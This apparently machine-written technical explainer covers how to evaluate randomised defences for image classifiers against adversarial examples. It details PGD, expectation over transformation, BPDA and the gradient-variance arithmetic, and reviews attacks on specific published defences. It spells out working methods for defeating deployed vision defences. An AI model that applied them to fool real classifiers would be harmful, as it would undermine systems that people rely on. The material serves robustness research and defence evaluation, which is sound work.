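# Testing randomised defences against adversarial examples: expectation over transformation and exact gradients

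## What randomised defences are and how gradient attacks test them

A randomised defence, also called a stochastic defence, protects an image classifier by making its output depend on random numbers that the program picks for each prediction. The classifier is a function that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "lorry", to an image. Normally it gives the same image the same label every time. With a randomised defence, the program might first resize the image by a random amount or add noise to the network's weights, so two runs on the same image can give different labels. One set of these random choices is called a *draw*.

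These defences are meant to counter adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier errs. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a king penguin that a standard network labels correctly, and a copy with a change too faint to see, which the network labels a chihuahua.

A colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Most experiments on randomised defences limit how far the attacker may move any single value. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the size of the largest change to any value is called the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale. The budget has to stay small for the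 test to mean anything. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker who may move every value by half the scale can turn any picture into plain grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess.

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers test only images that the classifier already labels correctly, as Xie and colleagues did with 5,000 photographs. In those papers, the percentages start from 100 instead of from the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

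The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. Most of the evidence here concerns *white-box* access, where the attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and the full details of the defence. For randomised defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, make one exception by letting the attacker know the distribution of the random numbers but not the values that will be drawn for the next prediction. Carlini and colleagues justify this exception by Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should stay safe when everything about it is public except a small secret that its owner can easily replace. Fresh random numbers meet this requirement, but a single random vector that the defender adds to every output would not, because an attacker could recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the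 observed one.

Randomised defences do better against attackers who lack white-box access. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that random changes to the input hamper an attacker who can only send queries and read the model's answers, because the noise disturbs the search. They found no evidence that such defences work against an attacker with white-box access.

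### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a maximisation problem. Every classifier of this kind has a loss, a number that is low when the network gives high probability to the true label and high when it does not. The attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. Their standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats this update:

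$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the true label, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for every pixel value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Software computes it by working backwards from the loss through every layer of the network. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly the step size $\alpha$. When the budget caps each value separately, this is the direction that raises the loss most steeply. The set $S$ contains the permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit.

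With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, an attack that starts from the original image moves a pixel value to the limit in four steps if its gradient keeps the same sign, and the value then stays there. If the sign keeps flipping, the value stays close to the original. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget and restart several times, keeping the best result. "PGD-10" means ten steps. A single step of size ε from the original image is the older fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation but is weaker.

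There is decent evidence that PGD finds most of what a gradient can find, at least on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. They also trained networks on PGD's adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and many later papers compare new defences against such a network.

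Those networks were deterministic, though, so the gradient at a given point was always the same. With a randomised defence, the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Successive steps may therefore improve the attack against different random draws of the defence, and can partly cancel. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws before each step.

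### Where the chance enters

*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) sorts randomised defences by whether they randomise the input, the hidden layers or the parameters.

The defence of Xie and colleagues randomises the input. It enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then pads it with zeros to 331 by 331, placing the picture at a random position in the frame. This gives 12,528 possible layouts. The defence requires no retraining and lowers accuracy on clean images by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the network. Xie and colleagues hoped that a change an attacker had tuned to one layout would fail against another. They did not test an attack on all the layouts at once, which they called computationally impossible.

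Some defences add noise inside the network. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) describes one called PNI, which by default adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights of each layer at every prediction. The spread of the noise is the spread of the weights multiplied by a coefficient that the network learns during training. Under ordinary training, this coefficient shrank almost to nothing in every layer, because noise does not help a network fit its training images. Some layers, mostly early ones, kept a substantial amount of noise only when Rakin and colleagues combined PNI with adversarial training. Other defences randomise the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. Stochastic activation pruning, for instance, sets a random selection of them to zero and scales up the rest.

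Purification defences put the randomness in a separate stage before the classifier, where a generative model tries to restore the image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. DiffPure adds random noise to the incoming image, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. The noise must be strong enough to mask the attacker's small changes but weak enough to preserve the subject of the picture. DiffPure can be used with any existing classifier.

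Purification is also the hardest of these designs to attack properly. To obtain a gradient, the attacker has to work backwards through every denoising step, and in a straightforward implementation memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Nie and colleagues observe that earlier purification papers avoided this memory use either by testing only with black-box attacks, which don't require access to the system's internals, or by using approximate gradients.

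### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose an attack on 1,000 test images fools an ordinary, deterministic classifier on 400 of them. Anyone can confirm those 400 failures by feeding the altered images to the classifier. A better attack might also fool it on some of the other 600, so the reported robust accuracy of 60% is an upper bound on the true figure. A high reported accuracy can therefore result from either a strong defence or a weak attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

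In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained networks with and without PNI on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a budget of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under PGD-10. Adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.60%, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When the attacker averaged over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the plain network. The same reversal occurred in all sixteen noisy configurations they tested, over two architectures and two budgets. The noise had made adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer, and even 44.50% is only an upper bound on the noisy network's robust accuracy.

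Athalye and colleagues call this effect *obfuscated gradients*. The defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient, but the adversarial examples still exist. They distinguish three causes. Gradients *shatter* when the defence contains an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or when the arithmetic becomes unstable. They are *stochastic* when they depend on the defence's random draws. They *vanish or explode* when the computation has so many stages that they shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. A randomised purifier can suffer from several of these at once, since it draws noise and runs its network many times in a row. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences with white-box claims from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and one in part.

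Defences therefore need to be tested with *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and no restriction beyond the agreed budget and access. Running a standard attack at its default settings does not count, and neither does intending to adapt without doing so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, without needing new techniques. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive evaluations, but a common failing was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without refitting it to the new one.

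Randomised smoothing also uses randomness: it labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The vote counts can be used to prove, with high confidence, that no change below a computed size can alter the prediction. This gives a lower bound on robustness against every attack within that size, whereas testing with attacks gives only an upper bound.

### Three faults in the tests

The simplest fault is to average over too few draws. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a stochastic defence, reports PGD results with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255, and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.34 points of that drop came from going from 10 to 20 draws, so the attack had not levelled off and 40 draws might well lower accuracy further.

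*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which presents another randomised defence, still uses five draws per step in its main PGD test on CIFAR-10, although it warns that attacks which ignore randomness overestimate robustness. The defence keeps 76.10% accuracy after 100 steps. The version of the standard AutoAttack suite for randomised models gave a similar 76.63%, which is some reassurance. The losses in *DRIFT* were for a different defence and may not carry over, but a test with more draws is needed to show whether five are enough.

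A wrong or approximate derivative is a separate problem that extra draws do not fix, because averaging misleading gradients reduces the noise but leaves the error. Sometimes the cause is numerical. When Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, they had to average over draws and also repair the backward computation, which was dividing by numbers close to zero and producing exploding gradients.

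More often the approximation is deliberate. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, is the technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced for defences with a stage that an attacker cannot usefully differentiate. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, and on the way back replaces the awkward stage with a differentiable substitute. If a cleaning step $g$ sits in front of a classifier $f$ and changes the image only a little, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the substitute can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one:

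$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of JPEG compression, which rounds numbers and so has no useful derivative. A compressed photograph looks much like the original, so the attack can treat compression as leaving the image unchanged when it computes gradients in the backward pass. The real defence has to stay in the forward pass, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both directions made the attack far weaker, and in one case useless.

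BPDA can greatly reduce a defence's measured robustness. PixelDefend, an early purifier, had a claimed robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, and its creators had dismissed differentiating through the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce that accuracy to 9%. A failed BPDA attack is much harder to interpret, since the defence may be robust or the substitute may be too crude. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) argues that high reported robustness in purification may come from the limits of the test unless the attack uses exact gradients, meaning derivatives of the whole pipeline with no part replaced.

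The remaining fault lies in how the evaluator counts successes after the attack. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If each draw labels it correctly with probability $p$, then all of $N$ independent draws do so with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.95$ the defence looks safe on a single try, but it survives twenty tries only about 36% of the time. In some of their tests, Athalye and colleagues used the opposite extreme and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries. If the defence labels an image correctly on half of all draws, ten correct labels in a row and ten wrong ones each have a probability of about one in a thousand. An evaluator who requires only one error in ten tries will therefore almost always record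 the image as broken, while one who requires all ten will almost always record it as robust.

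## How expectation over transformation estimates the gradient

Expectation over transformation (EOT) comes from work on physical objects, where the camera supplies the randomness. An adversarial image often stops working once someone prints it and photographs the print, because the angle, the lighting and the camera's noise all change the pixel values. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including those changes in the search. They chose a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and looked for an altered image $x'$ that makes a chosen wrong label $y_{\mathrm{adv}}$ likely on average:

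$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\mathrm{adv}}\mid t(x'))\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, the average over all transformations weighted by their probability. The full formula also has a penalty that keeps the transformed $x'$ looking like the transformed original.

Their first test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a mix of rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and brightness changes. Under new random transformations, the classifier gave the altered photographs the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average, and the correct label 0.9% of the time. They then treated rendering a 3D object on a screen as the transformation. For a fixed pose, each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern, plus a constant, so the derivative is easy to compute. The average success rate over 200 altered surface patterns was 83.4%.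 Finally, they 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled a toy turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10.

A defence that randomly resizes or shifts an image changes an adversarial example in much the same way as a moving camera does. Athalye and colleagues concluded in the same paper that defences based on random changes to the input are not secure, because an attacker can optimise over those changes. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar result for networks that label every pixel of a scene. Transforming the input made these networks much more robust when the attacker ignored the transformation, but helped only marginally when the attacker accounted for it.

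Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study of obfuscated gradients made EOT a standard tool against published defences. They also used it on defences that randomised the network rather than the image, so "transformation" now covers any random choice a defence makes. The method has also spread beyond images. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) averaged 16 gradients per step to attack a speech recogniser that adds random noise to the recording.

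### Exchanging the gradient and the expectation

Let $r$ stand for the random numbers in one draw, and $\ell(x,r)$ for the loss on image $x$ with that draw. The attacker wants to raise the average loss:

$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}_r[\ell(x,r)]$$

Computing $J$ exactly is usually out of the question. With Gaussian noise on every pixel value, it is an integral over thousands of dimensions. The attacker can avoid the integral by writing out the derivative of $J$ with respect to a single pixel value $x_i$:

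$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}=\lim_{h\to 0}\mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{\ell(x+he_i,r)-\ell(x,r)}{h}\right]=\mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{\partial \ell(x,r)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $he_i$ changes only that pixel value, by $h$. The first equality holds because a difference of averages is the average of the differences. The second moves the limit inside the average, which is the exchange of gradient and expectation that EOT relies on. The gradient of the average loss is therefore the average of the gradients for individual draws. Ordinary software can compute each of these gradients, and their mean over $m$ draws is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

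Swapping the gradient and the expectation is valid if the loss has a derivative at $x$ for almost every draw and its steepness near $x$ stays under a bound whose average over the draws is finite. Most image networks contain sharp bends because they use ReLU functions, which are zero for negative inputs and rise in a straight line for positive ones. These bends don't invalidate the swap, because an image almost never lands exactly on one and the slope on either side is finite. Jumps in the loss, however, can invalidate it.

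Suppose a defence takes a single number $x$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. For any given draw of the noise, the output is flat on both sides of the jump, so its gradient is zero, and averaging the gradients over a million draws still gives zero. The average output, which is the probability of a 1, rises smoothly with $x$, with a slope of about $0.4/\sigma$ at $x=0$. This slope is useful, but averaging the gradients of the draws cannot recover it. A defence that rounds pixel values has the same problem.

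With Gaussian noise there is a way around jumps. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, studied attacks on randomised smoothing, the method that classifies many noisy copies of an image. They point to a result called Stein's lemma, in which $F$ is the network's output for the true class and $\delta$ is the noise:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta[F(x+\delta)]=\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\,F(x+\delta)\right]$$

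The right-hand side contains no derivative of $F$, so it can be estimated even if the network returns only a label. But the resulting attack was weak, and Salman and colleagues suspected that the estimate varied too much from sample to sample.

Swapping the gradient and the expectation also assumes that the odds of each draw don't depend on the image. Stochastic activation pruning breaks this assumption, because the chance that it drops an activation depends on the activation's size, which depends on the image. The true gradient then has a second term for how the odds change with the image, which is left out when the gradients of individual draws are averaged. Athalye and colleagues still combined ten draws per step against this defence and found the gradients useful.

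### PGD with EOT, step by step

The attack is the PGD procedure of the previous section with an averaged gradient in place of a single one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, write out a version for attacking purifiers, which runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget ε of the original image.
2. Make $m$ new, independent draws of the defence's random numbers.
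3. Run the current image through the whole defence and the classifier once for each draw, and average the $m$ losses.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the current image.
5. Take an ordinary PGD step along the signs of this gradient, and return to the budget.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete, then output the image that had the highest average loss along the way.

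The notation EOT-5 means that $m=5$. An attack with 40 steps and five draws per step computes 200 gradients for each image. Averaging the gradients and summing them give the same result, because the next operation keeps only the sign. Step 6 has a small weakness when $m$ is low, because an image may have the highest average loss only by chance in its draws.

The attacker needs new draws in step 2 because a search that used the same few throughout could settle on an image that fools the classifier under those draws and hardly any others. Xie and colleagues had attacked their own resizing defence with a small fixed set of layouts, and Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfitted to the set. Some attackers reuse part of a batch to save computation. For the three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 poses per step and kept up to 32 from the step before, since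 each new pose had to be rendered, so at least eight were new every time.

*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) observes that even a perfect EOT average gives the gradient only at the current image $x$, with no information about it a short distance away. The paper combines EOT with a technique that smooths the loss over neighbouring images, and reports that the two work best together.

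### The error of an average

Let $g_1,\dots,g_m$ be the gradients from $m$ independent draws at the same image, and $\mu$ their expected value, which is the gradient the attacker wants. Let $V=\mathbb{E}\|g-\mu\|^2$ be the variance of a single gradient, added up over all the pixel values. The mean squared error of the average is then:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}g_k-\mu\right\|^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\langle g_j-\mu,\ g_k-\mu\rangle=\frac{V}{m}$$

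The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. When $j$ and $k$ are different draws, their errors are independent and each averages to zero, so the term vanishes. Only the $m$ terms with $j=k$ remain, and each equals $V$. The expected squared error is therefore $V/m$, so the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and halving it takes four times as many draws. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) give this derivation in *DIGN*, which presents a noise-based defence. They note that the error matters relative to the size of the gradient, as measured by $V/(m\|\mu\|^2)$. A defence can make this ratio large by increasing the variation between draws or by shrinking the part of the gradient they share.

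Since PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, an estimate is good enough if most of its signs are right. For example, if the gradient for a pixel value is $+1$ with probability 0.6 and $-1$ with probability 0.4, its mean is $+0.2$, so the attacker should raise the value. With an odd number of draws, the sign of the average is the majority sign.

| Draws per step | Chance of the right sign | Share of steps spent at the correct limit |
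|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 34% |
| 5 | 68% | 54% |
| 25 | 85% | 82% |
| 101 | 98% | 98% |

The last column tracks the pixel value through a long attack with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, assuming the odds stay the same throughout. With one draw per step, the value moves back and forth and is at the correct limit about a third of the time. It is on the correct side of its original value 82% of the time, so the attack still makes progress, but less than it could.

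The required number of draws rises steeply as the signal weakens. With odds of 51 to 49, the mean falls to 0.02, and getting the right sign 98% of the time takes about 10,000 draws. The signal is strong for some of an image's thousands of pixel values and weak for others, which is one reason accuracy under attack tends to fall gradually as evaluators add draws.

It might seem that an attacker could take many steps with one draw each and let the errors cancel over time. There is some theory behind this. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a result for smooth, convex problems, in which the error after $T$ steps is of the order of

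$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ now denotes a bound on the variance of the gradient estimate. Averaging over $m$ draws replaces $\sigma^2$ by $V/m$, so the second term becomes $\sqrt{V/(mT)}$. It depends only on the total number of draws, however the attacker divides them between steps. This may be part of the reason why one draw per step is sometimes enough, as *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports for its own defence, where EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD.

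However, the result does not fully carry over to PGD. Neural networks are not convex, and taking signs discards the size of each gradient. Suppose a pixel value's gradient is $+10$ on 20% of draws and $-1$ on the other 80%. The mean is $+1.2$, so the value should go up, but an attack with one draw per step moves it down four times out of five, and more steps push it further the wrong way. The attacker has to average the gradients before taking the sign. With ten draws, the average has the right sign 89% of the time, because a single $+10$ outweighs nine draws of $-1$.

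A low error means only that the estimate is close to $\mu$. When different draws need different perturbations, $\mu$ itself can be a poor direction, and using more draws will not improve it.

### Averaging the loss or averaging the probability

So far the attacker has averaged the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. There is another option, which is to average the probability over the draws first and take the logarithm afterwards. The two objectives and their gradients are:

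$$J_1=\mathbb{E}_r[-\log p_r],\qquad \nabla J_1=-\mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{\nabla p_r}{p_r}\right]$$

$$J_2=-\log \mathbb{E}_r[p_r],\qquad \nabla J_2=-\frac{\mathbb{E}_r[\nabla p_r]}{\mathbb{E}_r[p_r]}$$

$J_1$ is the average loss, and $J_2$ is the loss of the *expected classifier*, the deterministic classifier obtained by averaging the defence's output over all its randomness. The gradient of $J_1$ divides each draw's probability gradient by that draw's own probability, whereas the gradient of $J_2$ divides them all by the average probability.

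Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 under one draw and 0.01 under another. Averaging the loss weights the two probability gradients by $1/0.9\approx1.1$ and $1/0.01=100$, so the search concentrates on the second draw, where the image is already misclassified. Under $J_2$ the average probability is 0.455, and both gradients get a weight of $1/0.455\approx2.2$.

One possible change to the image lowers the second probability from 0.01 to 0.001. This barely affects the defence, but it raises $J_1$ by 1.15 and $J_2$ by only 0.01. Another possible change lowers the first probability from 0.9 to 0.5, which brings the defence much closer to an error. It raises $J_1$ by 0.29 and $J_2$ by 0.58. An attacker who averages the loss would therefore prefer the first change.

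The weights of 1.1 and 100 overstate the imbalance somewhat, because a probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to move. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The slope of $p$ with respect to the true class's logit is $p(1-p)$. When influence is measured on the logits, the already fooled draw has about ten times the influence of the other draw under $J_1$, while the draw that still classifies the image correctly has about nine times the influence under $J_2$.

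Salman and colleagues consider this difference crucial for randomised smoothing. Maximising $J_1$ looks for an image that fools the underlying network despite the noise, whereas maximising $J_2$ attacks the smoothed classifier itself. They report that the earlier work that suggested $J_1$ found its attacks ineffective. Their attacks on $J_2$ averaged the probabilities over up to 128 draws, and they saw little gain from using more.

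The estimate of $J_2$ is biased when $m$ is small, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. With one draw, the estimates of the two objectives are identical. As $m$ grows, the attacker's target moves from $J_1$ towards $J_2$, so an attack on $J_2$ with very few draws still has some of the fault in $J_1$ that $J_2$ was meant to avoid. Salman and colleagues nevertheless found that the biased estimate gave their strongest attacks.

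Sitawarin and colleagues compared four objectives against a defence that applies random transformations to several copies of an image and averages the resulting probabilities. The average loss was the weakest. Cross-entropy on the averaged probabilities did better, and two objectives that average the logits did best for every number of steps and draws they tried. These two were cross-entropy on the averaged logits and a linear loss, which is the gap between the highest averaged wrong-class logit and the averaged true-class logit.

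How well the objective matches the defence cannot fully explain this ranking. The defence averages probabilities, so the second objective matched it exactly, yet it produced a weaker attack than averaging logits. Sitawarin and colleagues give two reasons for the ranking. Softmax can make gradients vanish when the network is very confident, and stronger attacks in their tests had less variable gradients. Among the objectives they measured, gradients varied most with the average loss and least with the linear loss.

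The term EOT can refer to different objectives. The 2017 formula for physical objects averages the logarithm of a probability, while the 2018 formula for defences averages the network's output. Two papers that both report EOT-20 may therefore describe different attacks.

### Draw counts in practice

Wang and colleagues tested how much extra draws help in one setting. They built adversarial examples against a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using a budget of 4/255 and 40 PGD steps, and then submitted the same images to other systems. The table gives the share of images that each system misclassified and the computing time per image.

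| Draws per step | No purifier | Mean filter | JPEG compression | DiffPure | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.6% | 67.4% | 49.0% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 87.6% | 94.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 89.2% | 95.4% | 84.8% | 67.4% | 21.4 |

Going from one draw to five added between 7.6 and 18.6 percentage points, and going from five to ten added another 1.2 to 3.8. This roughly fits the $V/m$ rule, under which the first increase removes 80% of the original squared error and the second removes a further 10%. The time jumped at ten draws because the computations no longer fitted in memory at once. Wang and colleagues settled on five draws.

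That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it does not show that five draws are enough elsewhere. The attacker averaged over the randomness of the fast purifier, not that of DiffPure or any other target. More draws improve the gradient for the purifier under direct attack, but they do not reduce the differences between it and the targets. Success on the targets could therefore level off for reasons unrelated to the quality of the estimate.

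The defence of Ye and colleagues behaves quite differently. They freeze the weights of an adversarially trained network and train small added modules to cope with Gaussian noise on the input. They computed the gradients on 100 CIFAR-10 images for 32 draws of the noise and measured the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. The average cosine was 0.43 with noise but no modules, and 0.001 when the modules were added.

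If the gradients for an image all have similar lengths, an average cosine of $c$ implies that $V/\|\mu\|^2$ is about $(1-c)/c$, which is roughly 1.3 for noise alone and roughly 1,000 with the modules. Bringing the squared error below the squared size of the true gradient would then take two draws for noise alone and about a thousand with the modules. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy with the modules was 74.90% at five draws, 70.33% at 20 and 68.67% at 30. It was still falling at 30 draws, the highest number tested, as one would expect if the estimate was still mostly noise.

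The final version of this defence also filters the image after adding the noise. Its accuracy fell only from 80.49% at five draws to 79.67% at 30, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign of stability. It could equally mean that 30 draws are too few to find a usable direction. Ye and colleagues measured the cosines without the filter, so it isn't possible to tell from the published figures which explanation is correct.

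A number of draws that looks sufficient at a small budget can be too low for the same defence at a larger one. With a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of *DRIFT* was still dropping markedly at 20 draws, but at 1/255, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered it by only 1.06 points.

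## Early randomised defences attacked with and without averaging

The number of random draws an attack needs per step depends on the defence, and one was enough for several early randomised defences. This became clear only in 2022, four years after Athalye and colleagues attacked three of them with EOT.

### Random cropping, resizing and pruning

Guo, Rana and colleagues proposed several defences that transform an image before classifying it. Their random cropping defence cuts 30 patches of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 299 by 299, classifies each patch and takes a majority vote. Another deletes random pixels and fills the gaps so that neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible. A third, quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs and smooths over the seams. The best versions kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack they tried. Their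 white-box attacks failed, and they attributed much of this to the attacker not knowing the random numbers.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT alone against cropping. Quilting and pixel deletion have no usable derivative, so for those they added BPDA, which differentiates a simpler substitute in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0% even with the strongest defence, and the model gave every image the wrong label the attacker chose for it. The root-mean-square change to the pixel values was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 steps out of 255.

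The resizing and padding defence of Xie and colleagues, combined with an adversarially trained network, had already taken second place in the defence track of a contest at the NIPS machine learning conference, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The strongest attack Xie and colleagues tried left an Inception-v3 network with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They doubted that an attack on a large number of layouts would converge. Athalye and colleagues ran one for 1,000 steps, with 30 new layouts per step and a budget of 8/255, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. They counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times they tested it.

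Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, drew on game theory and treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game, where the best strategy is generally to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their defence takes an already trained network and randomly sets some activations to zero, mostly small ones. They tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues attacked it over many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step, and reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 9% at a budget of about 4/255 and 0% at 8/255.

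*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) traces that last result to a flaw in the attackers' re-implementation of the defence, which made the pruning weaker than it should have been. The EOT attack is not effective against the correct version. BPDA still reduces the defence's accuracy to 0.1% by running the pruned network forwards and differentiating the unpruned one. The unpruned network's gradient is not the true derivative of the defence, but it contains no noise from the pruning. The failure of the EOT attack with ten draws per step was therefore not evidence of robustness.

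### The same attacks with one draw per step

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), tested whether the published attacks had needed EOT. They took the code for five of these attacks, set the number of draws per step to one, and otherwise changed only the number of steps and the step size. Three were the attacks just described, although for Guo's defence they reran only the attack on cropping. The other two came from Tramèr and colleagues.

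One of those two targets, by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same answer. It replaces the network's ReLU functions with a rule called *k-winners-take-all*, which keeps the $k$ largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the loss stays nearly flat and then jumps, and the gradient at a single point gives only the slope of one small plateau. Tramèr and colleagues added randomness in their attack by averaging gradients over up to 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the defence is "not stochastic by itself", and they included it because the published attack relied heavily on EOT.

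The other target, by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, tries to detect adversarial examples. It compares an image's logits with those of noisy copies, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Roth and colleagues had tested it against PGD with EOT, and the attack mostly failed. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective to finding an altered image whose logits matched those of a genuine image from another class. The new objective alone cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and adding EOT cut it to 0%, so the objective contributed more to the attack than averaging did.

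The table gives the results of Gao and colleagues.

| Defence | Published attack (steps × draws) | Step size | Success | One-draw attack (steps) | Step size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo: cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 0.1 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.0% |
| Xie: resizing | 1,000 × 30 | 0.1 | 100% | 200 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Dhillon: pruning | 500 × 10 | 0.1 | 100% | 500 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Xiao: k-winners | 100 × 1,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 40,000 | 0.1/255 | 98.4% |
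| Roth: detector | 100 × 40 | 0.2/255 | 100% | 4,000 | 0.1/255 | 96.1% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that EOT was unnecessary in all five cases if the one-draw attack takes more, smaller steps. Some rows support this conclusion better than others.

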